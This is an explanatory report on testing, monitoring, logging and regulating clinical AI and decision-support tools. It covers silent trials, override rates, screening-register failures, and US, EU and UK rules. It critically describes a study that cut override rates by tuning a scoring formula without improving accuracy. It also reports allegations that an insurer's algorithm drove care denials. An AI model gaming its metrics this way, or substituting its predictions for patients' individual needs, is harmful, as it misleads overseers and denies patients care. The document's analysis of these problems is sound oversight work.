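Researchers have studied the early stages more than the later ones. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies of medical AI after its development and found only 18, few of which monitored a system in live use.

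### The local test

A local test is the easiest chance to catch a rule that doesn't match the guideline. In 2013, a New Zealand woman in her sixties had a slightly abnormal cervical smear. A specialist examined her in October, took another smear and found nothing wrong. The guideline then required smears after 12 and 24 months before she could go back to three-yearly screening. The national screening register wrongly counted the specialist's smear as the first of the two. When her October 2014 smear was normal, the register therefore scheduled the next one for October 2017 instead of October 2015. In July 2017 she had bleeding, and doctors found cervical cancer.

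*Ministry of Health (National Screening Unit)* (2020) reports that the screening unit told the Health and Disability Commissioner the software had worked as intended. The Commissioner thought the mismatch had probably existed since the register began. Testing one case with this history against a date worked out by hand would have exposed it. A hospital should write at least one such case for every branch of a pathway, because a random batch of old records may contain no patients from the rarer branches. It can also add awkward cases, such as a colonoscopy report with no pathology result.

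Testing on past records can also make a system look better than it is. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, warns about tests that exclude patients because of facts that emerged later. For example, a test of proposed colonoscopy dates might leave out everyone with bowel cancer, but in use the system may have to propose dates for patients whose cancer has not yet been diagnosed.

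### The silent trial

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, show that a model can test well on past data and still fail on new patients. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. On past images its AUC was 0.90. When the team ran it on new patients in Toronto without showing doctors the results, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model classed all 523 kidneys as obstructed.

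The researchers first suspected that the low score came from differences in the patients, who were younger than before and had a different mix of left and right kidneys. Adjusting for this raised the score only to 0.51. The main problem was the file format. The model had learned from JPEG images, and the new ones were PNG files. Converting them to JPEG raised the score to 0.85, and after further training the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial.

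Kwong and colleagues also checked the results by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal area. The model found all the obstructed kidneys in girls, but there were only six, so its true recall for girls could be as low as about 61%. A silent trial has to run long enough to include enough of the patients who matter most. The British colonoscopy tests had only eight patients who needed a cancer alert. If such patients were as common as in the London sample, a hospital that does 40 colonoscopies a day would see about 120 of them in 60 working days. If the system caught them all, its true recall would be at least 97%.

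Reporting results monthly also helps, because performance can decline during the trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital, that covered 1,052 admissions and added up the results each month.

The trial can also answer practical questions. At Parkland, it showed roughly how many flags staff would face each day. An NHS team tested AI for chest X-rays in this way and used the findings to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*).

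The team can compare the software's follow-up dates with those staff set during the trial. Some of the staff's dates will be wrong, so a specialist who doesn't know which date came from the software should settle disagreements. The hospital also has to decide before the trial what to do if the software's hidden output shows that a patient has missed a cancer check. Someone should tell the patient's doctor, and the team should record that it intervened.

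Even a perfect silent trial cannot show benefit, because nobody has acted on the output. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats a silent trial as preparation for a prospective trial, ideally a randomised one.

### Limited use, wider use and stopping

In the next stage, one clinic sees the proposals, and a clinician checks each against the record. At 40 colonoscopies a day and five minutes per check, this takes more than three hours a day, so few hospitals will keep it up for long. The pilot shows whether staff understand the proposals and whether approved dates turn into bookings. Staff who know they are part of a pilot probably check more carefully than they will later, so the error rate is likely to be lower in the pilot than in routine use.

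When more clinics join, the hospital can review a random sample of low-risk proposals instead of all of them. It may still want a clinician to approve every proposal for no follow-up after a large polyp.

The hospital should write down its conditions for stopping before any patient is affected, because a team that has spent a year on a system will find reasons to continue. Reasonable conditions might be:

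- The system tells a patient with a known cancer that no follow-up is necessary.
- A monthly sample contains more wrong proposals than the agreed limit.
- Approved proposals fail to reach the booking system.
- Nobody has worked through the queue of uncertain cases for a week.

The limits depend on how much harm an error could do, and there is no standard set. El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was more useful when tied to a corrective step, so it makes sense to specify the step along with the limit. Switching the system off doesn't remove the wrong dates already in patients' records, so staff also have to find everyone who received a proposal since the fault began.

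### What to log

That search is possible only if the hospital kept a record of each proposal. The table shows an invented entry for the woman with the 12 mm adenoma in the colonoscopy example, supposing she also had ulcerative colitis.

| What to log | Entry | Why it is useful later |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Two premalignant polyps, the largest 12 mm; colonoscopy report of 10 March 2026, pathology report of 17 March | Finds other patients whose reports the system may have misread |
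| Versions | British guideline of 2020; rule set 4; model and prompt version | Finds every date that came from an old rule or a bad update |
| Output | Colonoscopy due 10 March 2029 | Allows a reviewer to judge the proposal itself |
| Clinician's action | Rejected after 90 seconds; colonoscopy in March 2027 instead | Separates rejection, change, acceptance and no response |
| Reason | Ulcerative colitis, see clinic letter | Shows that the system misses colitis recorded only in letters |
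| What happened to the patient | Booked; attendance and result to follow | Shows whether the decision led to care |

The log must include patients for whom the system proposed nothing, or there will be no list from which to sample missed cases. It must also record "no response" separately, because its effect depends on the system's default. The last row takes longest to complete. A cancer that appears two years after a "no follow-up" should be linked to the original entry, even if another hospital diagnosed it.

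### The trouble with override rates

The override rate is the easiest figure to calculate from such a log, but a low rate on its own can mean either that the advice is good or that staff aren't checking it carefully. If two clinics each receive 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, and both override 5%, one could have caught every error and the other none.

| | Wrong proposals rejected | Right proposals rejected | Override rate | Wrong proposals accepted |
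|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 45 | 5 | 5% | 5 |
| Clinic B | 3 | 47 | 5% | 47 |

Staff at clinic A check proposals well, while those at clinic B do about as well as if they had rejected proposals at random. A falling rejection rate is also ambiguous, because the software may have improved or the staff may have stopped checking. Someone has to review a sample of both accepted and rejected proposals to find out which. It can also help to track how often staff open the report behind a proposal, and how often the system's dates match those that staff worked out before seeing its answer.

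*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) treats fewer overrides as success, but no clinician accepted or rejected any of the diagnoses it covers. An LLM, Qwen 2.5, diagnosed 6,689 cases of cardiovascular disease from archived hospital records. A formula scored each diagnosis, and the researchers counted it as overridden if the score was below a threshold. The override rate fell from 87.64% to 33.29% as they adjusted the formula and refined the model.

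The score combined the model's stated confidence, the similarity between its diagnosis and the one in the record, and the length of the answer. When the model rated its own reasoning as very clear, the formula was:

Score = 0.50 × confidence + 0.30 × similarity + 0.20 × length

A score of at least 0.55 counted as acceptance. If the model is fully confident (1.0) and its answer has the preferred length (1.0), but the similarity to the recorded diagnosis is only 0.1, the lowest value the method allowed, the score is 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.73. A diagnosis that barely resembles the doctor's therefore counts as accepted. A lower threshold would have reduced the override rate further without making any diagnosis more accurate. The formula also needs the recorded diagnosis, which doesn't exist while a doctor is still deciding what is wrong with a patient.

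Yu and colleagues say they penalised wrong acceptances more heavily than overrides when they tuned the thresholds. But they leave out two essential counts, the wrong diagnoses among the 4,462 the formula accepted and the correct ones among the 2,227 it rejected. A test of clinicians' trust would also need clinicians to take part, and the researchers plan to compare the formula with doctors' decisions in future work. Further research would then need to test whether patients got better care.

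### Alert fatigue

A high override rate is also ambiguous, because staff who see many irrelevant warnings learn to dismiss them all, including the few that matter. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) consider this alert fatigue unavoidable when a few useful alerts come with many irrelevant ones.

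Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the warnings. Reviewers judged from 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the type of warning.

In one of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney function alerts at almost the same rate (77.4% and 78.0%), but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that used the override rate to decide which alerts to switch off would have treated the two alike. It could have switched off the kidney alerts, which doctors should have followed far more often.

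The most common reasons for an override were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Reviewers often judged an override appropriate because the doctor promised to monitor, but this is justified only if the monitoring happens, which is another reason to log what happened to the patient. In all five studies that measured harm, inappropriate overrides were associated with more adverse drug effects.

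Sometimes a single rule causes a large share of a system's alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, but pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two types of blood thinner caused 49.8% of all the alerts. The software searched too long a period for overlapping drugs and did not use facts about the patient, such as heart test results. Override rates are therefore most useful when calculated for each rule, as a guide to which rules to examine first.

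These alerts mostly came from fixed rules about drugs, so the percentages don't apply to follow-up proposals. In the Kenyan trial, for instance, most of the advice was sound, but the panel found most of the officers' responses unjustified.

### Looking for patients wrongly told they need no follow-up

An override log doesn't include errors that nobody noticed. To find them, a hospital has to draw a random sample of patients the system classed as needing no follow-up and have someone read their full records. The reviewer shouldn't know what the system proposed. It helps to mix in some patients who do need follow-up, because a reviewer who expects every answer to be "none" may stop reading closely.

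Suppose the reviewer reads 300 records and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, each record would have a 99% chance of being correct, and the chance that all 300 were correct would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

If the error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 records would have about a 5% chance of containing no errors, so a clean sample would let the hospital rule out a rate that high with about 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of clean records gives the approximate error rate that can be ruled out at this confidence level, here 3 ÷ 300 = 1%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 clean records.

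A hospital that does 40 colonoscopies a day does about 10,000 a year. If half of these patients are told they need no follow-up, an error rate of 1% means that 50 people a year should have had another examination but were told they didn't need one. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only 80%, the sample with no detected errors is equivalent to 240 records, and the error rate could be 1.25%.

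Reading 300 records at five minutes each takes 25 hours, and reading 3,000 takes 250. A hospital can find more errors per hour by adding a targeted sample to the random one. For colonoscopy, staff could search the "no follow-up" group for words such as "pieces", "poor preparation" or "colitis" and read every match. Staff can't use the targeted sample to estimate the overall error rate, so they need to count its errors separately.

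### Failures after launch

A system that passed every test can still fail when something around it changes.

| Change | What goes wrong | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|---|
| New guideline | The system keeps using the old interval | The logged version is out of date; overrides of one rule rise, with similar reasons |
| New report template | The software no longer finds the polyp's size | Missing values jump on one day at one site |
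| Model update | The same report leads to a different proposal | The mix of proposals shifts on the date of the update |
| Broken booking link | Approved visits never reach the booking list | Approvals outnumber bookings |
| Worse results in one patient group | A group gets more wrong dates | Error rates differ by group while the average barely moves |

A guideline change may not affect the override rate if staff also remember the old rule and keep approving proposals that follow it. Someone therefore has to watch for new guidelines and compare them with the version in the log.

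A new template that misleads the software is easier to detect if it affects many patients. At 200 colonoscopies a week, with half the patients normally needing no follow-up, chance would keep the weekly no-follow-up share between about 43% and 57% in 19 weeks out of 20. A jump to 65% would stand out. If the template misled the software about only four patients a week, the share would rise to 52% and look normal. Weekly totals can reveal large faults, but finding small ones requires checking sampled records or individual fields.

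Changes in coding can have similar effects. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which rules fired wrongly or failed to fire because of how the software recorded the route by which a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug doesn't reach the rest of the body, so a rule meant for tablets might react to a cream.

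Before updating a model, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same saved cases, for which clinicians have already agreed the answers. It should check which answers changed as well as the total score, because a new version could get 194 of 200 cases right instead of 190 and still miss three site checks that the old one caught.

An overall error rate can also hide a problem in a small group of patients. Suppose the error rate is 5% for everyone, then rises to 15% among the tenth of patients whose records come from another hospital. The overall rate rises only to 6%. A random sample of 300 would include about 30 of these patients, too few to estimate their error rate reliably, so the hospital should sample extra records from groups it is worried about.

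Broken links between systems have affected many patients. Love Ballymena's *Encompass failures affected 44,657 referrals, including 1,423 for suspected cancer* (2026) reports communication failures in Northern Ireland's electronic record system. In England, the national referral service removes a referral from a hospital's worklist if nobody acts on it for 180 days, a rule meant to stop long lists from slowing the service down. HSSIB's *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026), from England's health safety investigator, found that some patients had disappeared from these lists before anyone booked their appointment, without the hospital knowing. Other referrals disappeared for unknown reasons.

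People often can't tell that a report meant for them has failed to arrive. In April 2026, Health New Zealand told doctors in Northland that 180 radiology reports, some from 2023, had never been sent. A local GP told Green in *HNZ blames IT error after 180 radiology reports weren't sent* that a doctor who requests a scan would usually notice if the report didn't arrive, but a GP who was only due a copy wouldn't know to look for it. A daily count of items sent and items received, with a list of those that don't match, would catch this kind of fault without relying on anyone's memory.

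### New Zealand's cervical screening register

In September 2023, New Zealand replaced the register involved in the 2013 smear case. The new register works out each person's next screening step and due date from pathway rules, according to the National Screening Unit. It was also supposed to manage invitations, recalls and reminders. An independent review later found that about 968,000 notifications had not been sent, according to Kai Tiaki's *Staff tried to raise alarm over cervical screening failings, say nurses* (2026).

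About 160,000 of these were messages that the register had triggered but not sent. The rest, more than 800,000 according to the Otago Daily Times' *Almost a million cervical cancer screening notifications not sent out*, were never triggered. (McBeth (2026), in *Cervical screening register went live with ‘known issues and missing functionality’*, puts this second group at more than 680,000, but the parts listed in the article add up to about 750,000.)

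The main cause was a rule about "inactive" people, those who hadn't used health services for three years. Because of this rule, the register didn't trigger about 495,000 invitations and held back another 108,000, together about 62% of the total. The rule would have avoided inviting people who had died or moved abroad, but it also excluded people who rarely see a doctor, who may need an invitation most. A phased rollout held back another 51,000 recalls and reminders, and faults in how the register closed cases stopped about 100,000 reminders.

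McBeth reports that the register went live with known faults and incomplete data from its predecessor, and that people interviewed for the review called it a "working prototype". Users hadn't tested it enough beforehand, and monitoring afterwards was inadequate. The project was short of staff once the money ran out. Clinical staff had no direct part in developing some functions, and nobody translated between them and the technical teams.

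Two nurses who work in cervical screening wrote in Kai Tiaki that staff had raised many of the problems for years. They also noted that screening coverage had kept improving in all population groups, partly because of a new test, so a manager who watched only that figure would have thought screening was going well. The register couldn't flag people as unscreened or overdue for screening, so there was no ready list of those it had missed. A monthly comparison of eligible people with invitations sent would probably have revealed the gap soon after launch.

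When the Otago Daily Times reported the failure, reviews of 13,000 cases had found no sign of harm. Health New Zealand has planned two years of repairs and will use that time to assess whether to keep the register in the long term.

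## Who is responsible, and who can stand in the way of an override

Nurses working with New Zealand's screening register could see its faults but had no power to correct them. A clinician who disagrees with an AI proposal may also lack the power to change it, even if the screen has a "reject" button. Regulators decide which systems must let a person overrule them, and courts decide who pays if the person was wrong. An employer or insurer can discourage overrides without forbidding them. Patients accuse a large American insurer of doing this.

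### United States: when advice is exempt from device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts decision support that meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heartbeat.
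2. It works from medical information, such as single test results, written reports and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and doesn't replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by showing which facts the software used, which were missing, how the patient's facts matched the guideline, and which version of the guideline applied. Software for urgent decisions does not meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review this information. FDA gives automation bias as a reason.

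One of FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. FDA treats it as a device, even though the decision isn't urgent and the developer trained the tool on 100,000 cases from ten sites, because the doctor can't see which facts the tool took from the record, whether the developer tested it on separate cases, or what influenced the suggestion most.

The criterion concerns what the software makes possible, so a product can be exempt even if the doctors who use it never open the explanation. The trials described earlier suggest that many reviews would be poor even if they did.

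FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the American law firm Covington, explains the main change. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer a list of options, even when only one made medical sense. FDA still interprets the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

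The new examples include care pathways. Software may assign a patient with chronic low back pain to one pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon, if a professional reviews the recommendation. The same software remains under FDA oversight if it is for people with acute back pain after an injury.

This protects developers less than a true exemption would, because the guidance isn't binding and FDA could change its enforcement policy. Covington also points out that FDA doesn't define when a single option is "clinically appropriate" or directly address how AI products could meet the criteria.

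### European Union: duties that start in 2027 and 2028

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, classify clinical decision support as high-risk and put appointment scheduling in the lowest risk category, which has no specific legal requirements.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, one of two articles on human oversight, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. These people must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation.

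The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the organisations that use such systems, including hospitals. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is short for follow-up care. If software schedules a colonoscopy in three years instead of three months, the hospital could lawfully delete the log long before anyone notices the error, unless another law requires it to keep the record.

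These duties don't apply yet. Dennstädt and colleagues give August 2026 as the deadline, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed it, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties will now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately.

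Even then, a system already on the market is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design. A company that launches an interval calculator in July 2028 could go on selling it unchanged without meeting Article 14. Even if their design does not change, systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals.

Lawmakers also softened a duty that already applies. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level.

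The rules for medical devices may change again, because the European Commission (2025) has proposed a revision of the device laws that would also amend the AI Act. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), the proposal would move medical devices to Section B of the Act's product list. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products in that section, so Articles 14 and 26 would no longer bind developers and hospitals directly. The July 2026 regulation made this change for machinery but not for medical devices.

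Giving people the power to override may not be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on developers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer can warn a nurse about over-reliance, but only the hospital can give her five minutes instead of thirty seconds to check each date.

### United Kingdom: device rules and NHS safety standards

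Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act. In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software that its manufacturer intends for medical purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Manufacturers can certify most products in the lowest risk class themselves, but an independent body must assess those in higher classes.

The NHS has two further standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use the software. They can apply even if a product isn't a medical device. Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, to oversee a log of possible hazards and a safety case. For an interval calculator, the hospital's log might include "pathology result arrives after the date is set", along with the person who checks for it. The device rules and the NHS standards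 have both been under review, so a hospital should confirm which versions are in force before it buys a system.

### Three tools under these rules

The table applies the rules to a reminder tool, an interval calculator and a system that books appointments by itself. These are interpretations, not rulings by a regulator, and the details of a real product could change them.

| Tool | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
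|---|---|---|---|
| Reminds patients of visits that a clinician has approved | Administrative software, not a device | Minimal risk | Probably not a device; NHS standards may apply |
| Proposes a colonoscopy interval and shows its facts and rule | Possibly free of device rules in practice | Probably a device and high-risk | Probably a device; NHS standards apply |
| Chooses the interval and books without approval | Probably a device | Probably a device and high-risk | Probably a device; NHS standards apply |

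What a reminder says and who receives it can affect whether American law treats the software as a medical device. The law excludes software that handles appointment schedules, so a message such as "Your appointment is on Tuesday" doesn't make the software a device. FDA also accepts software that reminds a doctor to order an HbA1c test for a diabetic patient. But software that works out that the patient needs the test and tells the patient directly is a device, because it makes a recommendation to someone who isn't a health professional. FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products of this kind.

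An interval calculator like the NHS colonoscopy system has a fair chance of meeting the American criteria, because it reads written reports rather than images and a doctor can compare each extracted fact with its source. An LLM that returned only "three years" would be more like the mammogram tool. American colonoscopy guidelines also give some intervals as ranges, so more than one date may be appropriate, and a cautious developer would show the whole range.

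Software that only finds a slot for a date a doctor has chosen is doing clerical work. If it also chooses the date and books without asking, no professional has a recommendation to review, so it seems unlikely to meet the third and fourth criteria. Choosing when a patient with polyps returns is a medical decision, even if the product is called a scheduling tool. A developer in the EU might use that label because, under the July 2026 regulation, automation and convenience alone are not safety functions.

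American rules for these more independent systems are still at an early stage. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). The FDA's approach considers how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the approach but wants refinements. An automatic reminder acts independently but can do little harm, while a system that books cancer checks by itself would rate high on both measures.

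### Liability for accepting and for rejecting

When a patient is harmed, American and English courts decide compensation claims against clinicians under negligence law, not device rules. The main issue is whether the clinician's care met the professional standard, so neither following the software nor overruling it is a complete defence. Suppose a doctor approves a three-year interval for a patient whose large polyp was removed in pieces. Saying that the system proposed it is a weak defence if a competent colleague would have read the report. A doctor who rejects a correct date is liable only if the patient shows that the decision was substandard and caused harm. A recorded reason helps the doctor explain the decision.

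A hospital can be liable for its employees' mistakes, and perhaps for its own, such as starting to use an AI system without testing it. The patient may also have a claim against the developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, so it isn't clear how they would divide liability.

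Experiments with mock jurors suggest that rejecting AI advice can increase a doctor's risk. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which a treatment decision harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants were more lenient towards a doctor who accepted the advice than towards one who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, participants showed no similar leniency towards a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

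Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. About three-quarters sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the problem, but only half to two-thirds did if the AI had missed it too. In some versions of the case, participants were more lenient when they were told how often the AI was wrong.

A care pathway usually represents standard care, so the first experiment implies that a doctor is safest accepting it. That could discourage good overrides, such as rejecting naproxen for the woman with poor kidney function. But the participants read short summaries and answered alone. A real jury would hear expert witnesses, who could explain why the standard plan was wrong for her.

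### nH Predict: the allegations

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a rehabilitation facility. Its maker, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest American health insurer. The tool compares a new patient with about six million others and predicts a number of days. As a planning aid, this is much like a proposed follow-up date. The dispute is about whether UnitedHealthcare used the prediction to decide when to stop paying.

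Patients and families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The patients were insured through Medicare Advantage, in which private companies provide the benefits of Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes the case of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before, according to the plaintiffs, an algorithm determined that he needed no more. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

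The newsletter also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target for staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the tool predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor said. No court has yet decided whether this is accurate.

If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so one extra day would be five times the amount allowed. If the target applied to the average, someone with 100 such patients could add 20 days in total. Two patients who each needed ten more days would use all 20, and the other 98 would have to leave on schedule.

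The complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Many reports of the case call the first figure a "90% error rate". At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and no one would know how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong denials could be far below 90%. The figure also describes the insurer's decisions, not the accuracy of the tool's predictions.

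More broadly, many patients seem never to appeal a denial. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

### The insurer's reply and the state of the lawsuit

In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), UnitedHealthcare calls the allegations unfounded and says that only medical directors decide on coverage, using Medicare's criteria. It says its support team uses the naviHealth tool to suggest suitable care and help patients and families plan the next step.

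Both descriptions could be partly true. A medical director may sign every denial while the staff who prepare the cases work towards the predicted date. The outcome may therefore depend on evidence of how the staff worked as well as on who made the formal decision.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law barred most of the plaintiffs' claims. He allowed two to go ahead, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith implied by law in a contract. He did not decide whether the allegations were true.

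In March 2026, another judge in the case ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how nH Predict was built, whether it was designed to replace doctors, and what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. By October 2026, the case had not gone to trial and was moving towards a decision on whether the plaintiffs could represent a much larger group of patients.

Other insurers face similar claims. Humana, which also used naviHealth's services, is defending a case over nH Predict. Cigna patients allege that a different system let the company's doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second. If this is true, a doctor approved every denial but had no time to review any of them. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the patients asked a California court to let them represent 3 million members.

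### Medicare and state rules on algorithmic denials

Medicare's rules limit what an insurer can do with such a prediction. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and consider each patient's own circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, told insurers in February 2024 that an algorithm may help with a decision, but that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending coverage. Before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, a doctor or another suitable professional has to review the case.

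Since January 2025, California has allowed only licensed professionals, not AI systems, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Arizona and several other states have passed similar laws. But state laws generally can't regulate coverage decisions by Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law takes precedence. Most of the claims against UnitedHealthcare failed for the same reason.

These rules specify who must make the decision, but that person still needs enough time and freedom to disagree. A doctor who has only a second per case, or a target to meet, can on paper satisfy a requirement for human review without changing anything for the patient.

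### An override that staff can afford to use

A hospital could create the same problem by setting a target for how often staff agree with the system. In the London colonoscopy audit, the system's proposal was wrong for 7 of the 95 patients it was suitable for. At that rate, a nurse who reviews 200 such proposals a month would need to change about 15. If her manager expects her to agree with the system 95% of the time, she can change only 10 without missing the target, so she has a reason to let about five patients keep the wrong date even if she spots every error.

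Extra work can also discourage overrides. If accepting a date takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a ten-minute form, those 15 changes take the nurse two and a half hours a month. The hospital can shorten the form, give her a named doctor to ask when she is unsure, and set aside time for the review. The words "authority" and "support" in Article 26 could reasonably cover these measures.

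Someone also has to decide what happens while a disagreement is unresolved. When an insurer stops paying, the patient may have to leave or pay the bill before the appeal is over, so even a successful appeal can come too late to restore the missed care. If a nurse at a clinic thinks a patient should return in three months and the software proposes three years, the clinic can hold the earlier slot until a doctor decides. This is a safer default because the clinic can easily release an unneeded slot but can't undo a delay of almost three years.
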